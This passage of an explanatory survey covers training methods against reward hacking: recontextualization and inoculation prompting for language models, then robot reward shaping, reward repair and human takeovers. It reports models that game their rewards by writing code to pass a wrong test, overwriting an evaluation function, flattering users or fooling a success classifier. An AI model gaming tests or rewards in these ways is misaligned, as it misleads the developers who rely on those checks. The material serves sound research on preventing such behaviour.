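1. The model generates answers to a prompt that discourages cheating, or to a neutral one.
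2. The usual reward scores the answers, flaws included.
3. The model trains on the answers as if they had been replies to a prompt that is more tolerant of cheating.

The model draws an answer $y$ from $\pi(y \mid x_{\text{gen}})$, but the update changes $\pi(y \mid x_{\text{train}})$. People choose both prompts and do not change the reward. The prompt $x_{\text{gen}}$ makes cheating rarer in the data. If a cheat still appears and earns a high reward, training links it to $x_{\text{train}}$, which allows cheating, so the model may be less likely to cheat without permission.

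Recontextualization, like hindsight relabelling, changes the request after the attempt. Hindsight relabelling replaces the original goal with one the robot did reach, so that the example is true. Recontextualization usually makes the example less accurate, for instance by presenting an honest, general solution as a reply to a request to pass the tests at any cost.

One experiment paired each request with a crude measure of quality, such as the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a judge selected the best by that measure, and the model was trained on the selected answers. Its answers were also scored separately, from 0 to 10, on how far they exploited the measure. The results are averages over five runs.

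When the prompts for generation and training were the same, exploitation increased, even if both discouraged it. When the generation prompt discouraged exploitation and the training prompt encouraged it, the exploitation score fell to 0.34 below its starting point. With the prompts swapped, the score rose by 1.3 to 1.85 points. On requests that openly invited exploitation, a model with ordinary training scored 3.97, compared with 2.22 after recontextualization. Answer quality stayed at about 9.2 out of 10.

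The second prompt worked better when it was a general invitation to overfit the criteria than when it named the specific trick. Developers may therefore be able to use the method without predicting exactly how a model will cheat.

In the other coding experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4.1-mini three tests for each problem, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of these tests a solution passed, so the highest reward went to solutions written to give the wrong output for the first test. The researchers again selected high-scoring answers and trained the model to imitate them.

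| Request at test time | Training | Correct solutions | Cheating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Recontextualization | over 53% | about 11% |
| Ordinary | Standard | – | up to about 33% |
| Invites cheating | Recontextualization | over 35% | under 35% |
| Invites cheating | Standard | under 15% | over 60% |

The first row shows the strongest form of recontextualization, in which prompts discouraged cheating when the model generated answers and encouraged it when the model trained on them. Changing the prompts improved the model's behaviour even when the researchers trained on a single answer per problem, chosen without the flawed reward. Some of the benefit therefore comes from teaching the model to act as if the discouraging instruction were always present.

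Both experiments trained one model through rounds of selection and imitation, which applies less optimization pressure than a long reinforcement learning run. The 2026 conference version adds a task in which a model can overwrite its evaluation function, a loophole like Qwen3-4B's, and reports that recontextualization also prevents this overwriting.

In one reinforcement learning experiment, part of the effect came from limiting the updates. The algorithm ignored many of the answers because they came from a different prompt. Random replacement prompts had a comparable effect, so limiting the updates may have mattered more than the meaning of the prompts.

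### What recontextualization costs

A model that repeatedly trains on honest answers to requests for cheating may learn to ignore instructions. Azarbal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward that favoured both flattery and quality. Recontextualization reduced flattery without lowering quality on prompts that tempted the model to flatter. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model scored 60.1 before this training, 57.6 after standard training and about 55.5 after recontextualization. On AlpacaEval, a broader test of helpful answers, it scored 31.8 after standard training and between 29.3 and 31.9 after different versions of recontextualization.

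In the keyword experiment, the strongest version of recontextualization lowered accuracy on IFEval by 0.9 percentage points, whereas standard training raised it. Recontextualization also makes it harder to get a model to misbehave on request. This is usually welcome, but could hinder a developer who wants the model to look for loopholes in a test.

Recontextualization hurts performance more when the reward is already good. In one test, the scoring system caught 95% of dishonest answers. Standard training produced an average true reward of 1.90 and 4.4% dishonest answers, while recontextualization produced 1.71 and 6.0%. Developers who do not know how flawed their reward is cannot tell beforehand whether the method will help.

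### Inoculation prompting

A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and removes it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied this to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. If the examples contained code that worked only on the visible tests, the prompts asked for such code. In four settings, the models learned less of the undesired behaviour and kept most of the desired skills. The prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training were also the best at preventing models from learning it.

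The methods differ in which prompt they change:

| Method | Prompt that produced the answers | Prompt used in training | Effect on cheating under ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, fixed examples | Unchanged | Requests cheating | Less than with standard fine-tuning |
| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Requests cheating | Requests cheating | Varies widely between runs |
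| Recontextualization | Discourages cheating or is neutral | More tolerant of cheating | Less than with standard training |
| Honest answers from a cheating prompt | Requests cheating | Neutral | More than before training in GPT-4o-mini |

Inoculation is less dependable in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data. Asking the model to cheat produces more cheating for the reward to reinforce, which may cancel some of the protection. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, some inoculated runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding ability most. Khalifa and colleagues nearly eliminated hacking on their puzzle with inoculation, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

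The protection may also disappear when the prompt changes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on examples of insecure code, each with a system prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil. Earlier work had found that training with this prompt reduced the harmful behaviour that insecure code examples can cause on unrelated questions. The GPT-4.1 models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones.

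## What control over behaviour do people give up?

Developers can add a penalty when screening fails to stop a language model from cheating. HuGE's annotators can't penalize the robot, because their answers never become a score. This protects the robot from their mistakes but also leaves them no direct way to object to what it does.

Suppose the cabinet robot knows two ways to open the door. The direct way takes 10 steps and knocks a glass off the counter. The other goes around the glass and takes 14 steps. The goal is a door angle, so both count as complete successes.

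### What a goal state leaves out

A goal state describes how things should be at the end of an attempt. Much of what people want concerns something else:

| What people might want | Why an open door as the goal does not express it |
|---|---|
| Open the door gently | A yanked door ends at the same angle as one the robot eases open |
| Leave the glass intact | The goal contains the door's angle and nothing about the glass |
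| Keep the arm away from a lit burner | By the end of the attempt, the arm has moved on |
| Take extra steps to save a glass, but not a paper cup | An attempt either reaches the goal or misses it |
| Close the door whenever someone leaves it open | The task has no end |

Designers can add the glass to the goal by asking for an open door and an unbroken glass, but they have to think of the glass beforehand. An attempt that breaks the glass then counts as a failure, as bad as one that never touches the door. If designers use a photograph as the goal, it covers every visible object without their having to list them, but a robot that harmlessly nudges a plate may then fail.

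*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A rule against breaking vases would not stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging a wall. One remedy is a general penalty for changing the environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds that the penalty must still allow intended effects, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

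The size of the penalty therefore matters. If opening the door earns a reward of 1 and rewards are multiplied by 0.95 per step, the direct way is worth 0.60 and the detour 0.49. A penalty of 0.2 at the end of the attempt lowers the value of the direct way to 0.48, just enough to make the detour better. The same penalty would not stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette worth 1.

Some routes to a goal should always be off limits. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) gives an agent a state to reach and, separately, states to avoid on the way. Avoidance is a hard constraint in this setup, because an attempt that enters a forbidden state can no longer satisfy the instruction.

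Tasks that unfold over time need a record of the past. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can in theory add this record to the state, but that doing so scales poorly. For the cabinet, a flag could record whether the arm has touched the glass. Hindsight relabelling would then label a careless attempt as "door open, glass touched", and the robot would not learn it as a way to reach "door open, glass untouched". But each added flag doubles the number of combinations, so 20 flags have about a million.

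*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* uses negative feedback to discourage actions that led away from the goal. This kind of feedback would not help with the original goal, because the careless attempt achieved it by opening the door.

Rewards cannot express every task either. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If a Markov reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, then going left in some places and right in others is optimal too, even though that breaks the rule. Not breaking a glass is easier to express, because a reward can subtract points when the glass breaks.

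### Making the damage rarer

When human input only steers data collection, an annotator can influence only how often the robot practises near the broken glass. Even that requires departing somewhat from the instructions, because HuGE's annotators are meant to judge which of two images is closer to achieving the task, and an honest annotator may well choose the one with an open door beside a broken glass.

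Suppose the annotators prefer images with an unbroken glass anyway, and their answers reduce the share of successful attempts that use the direct way, which breaks the glass, from 60% to 10%. A robot that imitates its relabelled attempts will still break the glass about one time in ten, because both ways always open the door. Screening out the attempts that break the glass could lower the rate further, but it would not teach the robot that breaking a glass is worse than leaving it intact.

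A value learner does worse, because once it has tried both routes often enough, it learns that the direct one is worth 0.60 and the detour 0.49, and it breaks the glass every time. The annotators' preference affects only how soon it learns this, which protects it from mistaken steering but also stops a justified objection from changing what it ends up doing.

### Scoring the finished drawing

In HuGE's drawing task, people used their judgement again after training. The robot had 12 steps to draw the letter U and five possible actions at each step, which makes about 244 million sequences. According to Torne and colleagues, only one solution was optimal, because every stray stroke left a mark.

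This makes drawing unusually well suited to a goal image, because the finished picture shows much of how the robot made it. Even so, the researchers had no formula for judging a U that was slightly crooked or had an extra line, so they used the two annotators' ratings from 0 to 10, which they called a "Human Alignment Score".

Researchers can see from a score of 4 that a drawing is poor, but the robot never learns from the score. They could respond by training for longer, collecting more comparisons or choosing a different goal image. They could also save several versions of the policy and keep the one with the highest score. That choice would let people influence the final behaviour, but their scoring errors would affect it too.

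### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based reward shaping seems to let human judgements into the reward without corrupting it. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) to explain why some bonuses mislead agents. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

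The remedy is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add this bonus when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

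$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T).$$

Designers set the potential to zero in any state that ends the attempt, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started.

For the cabinet, let the potential be 0 at rest, 0.4 with the gripper on the handle and 0.7 with the door ajar. An open door ends the attempt. With a discount of 0.9, the bonuses are:

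| Move | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Rest to handle | $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0 = 0.36$ | 0.36 |
| Handle to ajar | $0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.23$ | 0.21 |
| Ajar to open | $0 - 0.7 = -0.70$ | −0.57 |

The bonuses add up to zero, even if the robot lets go of the handle and grasps it again on the way to opening the door. If the designers instead rewarded every increase in potential without penalising decreases, a robot that kept grasping and releasing the handle would get a return of about 2.1. Opening the door directly, for a reward of 1, would give a return of about 1.5 including bonuses.

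The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. With discounting, the bonuses around a loop do not cancel exactly, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no policy can raise its total return by looping. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of any other form may change the best policy unless designers know more about the environment.

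HuGE's goal selector could supply the potential by giving higher numbers to states that people judge closer to the goal. If annotators mistook a hidden door for an open one, the robot would earn a bonus for hiding the door and lose it by the end of the attempt. The mistake could slow learning but would not change which policy is best.

The same cancellation applies to the glass. Suppose the annotators lower the potential of every state with a broken glass by 5 points. The robot loses 4.5 points when the glass breaks, but the later bonuses return the full discounted amount by the time the door is open, so the direct way is still the best policy. This kind of shaping withstands people's mistakes because their judgements don't affect which policy is best. For the same reason, it gives them no more control over the final behaviour than HuGE does.

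Potential-based shaping does not guarantee safe or fast learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that could see only a small area around them to cross a grid through a single gap in a line of lava. When the potential was based on the length of the shortest open path, the agents learned faster than without shaping. When it was based on straight-line distance, they learned no faster than without shaping and died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

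Lava can attract the agent because the potential is set to zero when an attempt ends. The potentials were negative elsewhere, so stepping into lava halfway across earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The agent lost nothing overall by surviving, but PPO learns partly from rewards over short stretches. In a kitchen, the equivalent would be more broken glasses during training. None of the 20 runs learned the task when the bonus rewarded progress but did not penalise moving back.

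Advice about actions is harder to express as a potential than advice about states. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), an agent whose potentials depend on its actions must add them back when choosing an action, or it may choose wrongly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for turning any advice into a potential, but the method later proved able to change the best policy. The method's successor reduces the advice's weight to zero by the end of training, much as Knox and Stone's approval bonus faded.

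### Repairing a reward that people wrote

People who want to change the final behaviour need some way to change the objective. Preference-based reward repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, limits how they do so. A designer writes a reward, and people's comparisons train a correction $g$ that the program adds to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

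In each round, the agent learns to maximise the current reward. People then compare its attempts with those of a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task that need not be good. The correction to the written reward has to fit their answers, but training also keeps it close to zero for pairs the written reward already ranked correctly. For pairs ranked wrongly, training discourages changes to the preferred attempt's score, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the rejected one.

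If people compared the two ways of opening the cabinet and 88% preferred the detour, the Bradley-Terry formula would score the detour about 2 points higher. PBRR would produce this gap mainly by subtracting points for breaking the glass and would leave the reward for opening the door nearly unchanged.

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose written rewards were known to cause hacking:

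| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdown rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules even at low infection rates |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
| Driving a fleet of cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars could not merge |
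| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | Never watered all the tomatoes |

Within the number of comparisons allowed, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, on all four tasks. After two corrections, it was well ahead on three tasks and tied with the best alternative on the traffic task. It also outperformed the reference policy on every task. These results are averages over three runs.

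The three parts of the training rule mattered. Fitting the correction to the preferences alone made performance lower and much less stable, because the corrected reward began to favour poor actions that the reference policy had taken.

A theorem shows that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of attempts and make no errors in their preferences. Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out hacking in the sense of performing worse than the reference policy, but the agent's performance could still be mediocre.

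In these experiments, a simulation generated all the preferences from the true reward, so the tests did not include a mistake that many people share. The feedback that lets people object to a broken glass can also make a correct reward wrong. Suppose the written reward uses a hinge sensor and correctly ranks an ajar door above a hidden, closed one. If most people prefer the hidden door, PBRR treats this ranking as an error and lowers the ajar door's score.

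Repaired rewards can also fail. When the researchers trained new policies on them for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

### Corrections beside a success test

A person can also take the controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for real robots in which an operator watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.

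Before training, people steer the robot by hand to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the program adds each correction to both the collection of demonstrations and the collection of the robot's own experience, and each update draws equally on the two.

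The robot uses an off-policy algorithm to estimate the value of the operator's corrections from what followed, rather than simply copying them, so a correction that leads to failure should get a low value. The results for some of the tasks are below. The imitation policies learned from the same amount of human data.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
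|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and HIL-SERL 100%. HIL-SERL's policies were also 1.8 times as fast.

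People still define success by choosing the classifier's examples, and in grasping tasks, designers add a small penalty for using the gripper. If operators include images of broken glasses among the failures, breaking a glass earns no reward. But if the classifier checks only the door, corrections that guide the arm around the glass show the robot only that the detour works. Using a classifier also reintroduces the risk that the robot will fool its success test.

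A correction can even raise the value of the mistake it fixes. Suppose the robot grips the handle badly, and the operator fixes the grip and opens the door 20 steps later. With a discount of 0.95, the bad grip gets a value of about 0.36 from that success, instead of the zero it would have had without help. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because these inflate the estimated values and can make training unstable.

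Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address this problem with a method called PACT. It treats each takeover as a judgement that the operator's action $a_{\text{human}}$ was better than the one the robot was about to take, $a_\pi$. If the robot's value estimates disagree, PACT calculates the gap

$$A = \max\left(Q(s,a_\pi) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\, 0\right)$$

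and subtracts up to that amount from the values it teaches for the steps that led to the takeover. A second network, trained on demonstrations to estimate progress, finds those steps by looking for a drop in progress. PACT also pulls the policy towards the operator's action and pushes it away from its own.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Training time, HIL-SERL | Training time, PACT |
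|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% | 95% | 23 min | 21 min |
| Insertion | 73% | 90% | 52 min | 30 min |
| Pick | 67% | 95% | 75 min | 47 min |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 111 min | 95 min |
| Assembly | 10% | 62.5% | 143 min | 122 min |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 81 min | 63 min |

The share of steps that needed a person also fell, from 47.1% to 32.3%. HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, but the tasks and robots differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

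Other successors also use corrections as more than data. *ReF-HIL* (2026) objects that stored corrections don't preserve the person's judgement that the robot should behave differently. It uses successful human experience as a reference for the robot's value estimates. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward, and uses the operator's actions to directly train a policy that adjusts a fixed, pretrained one. That paper also describes ConRFT, which fine-tunes vision-language-action models with human guidance, and SHaRe-RL, which adds task structure and limits on force for industrial assembly.

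With PACT, an operator who takes over just before the arm hits the glass can mark the robot's action as wrong, but the correction may be incomplete. An arm that swings straight towards the handle can appear to make steady progress, and PACT would then leave the values of the earlier steps unchanged and change only the policy's choice near the takeover. If the operator takes over by mistake, PACT trains the policy to prefer the worse action, whereas HIL-SERL only gathers more data about that action.

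### Who can correct the robot?

Defenders of steering argue that a simple objective that people can check is easier to oversee than a learned one. Designers can test a hinge sensor by opening and closing the door repeatedly, and they can list what it fails to measure, but they cannot test a reward network on every image the robot might produce. Torne and colleagues add that people may give unreliable answers or not know the best way to do a task, so their errors should not pass directly into the policy.

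The PBRR experiments give this argument some support. The performance of several competing methods fell or fluctuated as they collected more preferences, because small changes in a learned reward could cause large changes in behaviour. A developer without access to the true reward could not tell which rounds had gone well.

Critics reply that an objective can be easy to check and still omit what matters, and that limiting people to steering data collection takes away their means of correcting the agent's final behaviour. The hinge sensor, for example, works perfectly but doesn't detect that the glass has broken. Najar and Chetouani point out that designers struggle to write an evaluation function that anticipates every aspect of a task. They place human input on a spectrum that starts at autonomous learning. Further along it, people's input gives more direct information about the best policy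 and more control over learning. However, even close control during training can have little effect on the final behaviour if the input only steers data collection and a value learner determines what is kept.

People keep other kinds of control. A goal-conditioned policy accepts new goals after training, so a user can ask for a half-open door without retraining the policy, if the robot has practised reaching that position. People can also inspect the finished policy and refuse to use it. Neither option lets them rule out a particular way of opening the door unless the designers have already included the glass in the state.

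Much of the control that annotators lose goes to the designers, who choose the goal, the success test and any forbidden states. The 109 people who compared kitchen images for HuGE could not have added a rule about broken glass, even if they had all wanted one. In PBRR and PACT, by contrast, ordinary comparisons or takeovers can change what the robot tries to do without anyone rewriting the task.

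Designers could let annotators steer exploration freely and report harms separately. The designers would check each report before adding a penalty or a forbidden state, so if annotators all misread the camera image in the same way, their mistake would not automatically change the objective. This would keep most of steering's protection against bad feedback, but corrections would be slower, and annotators would depend on the designers to act on their reports.
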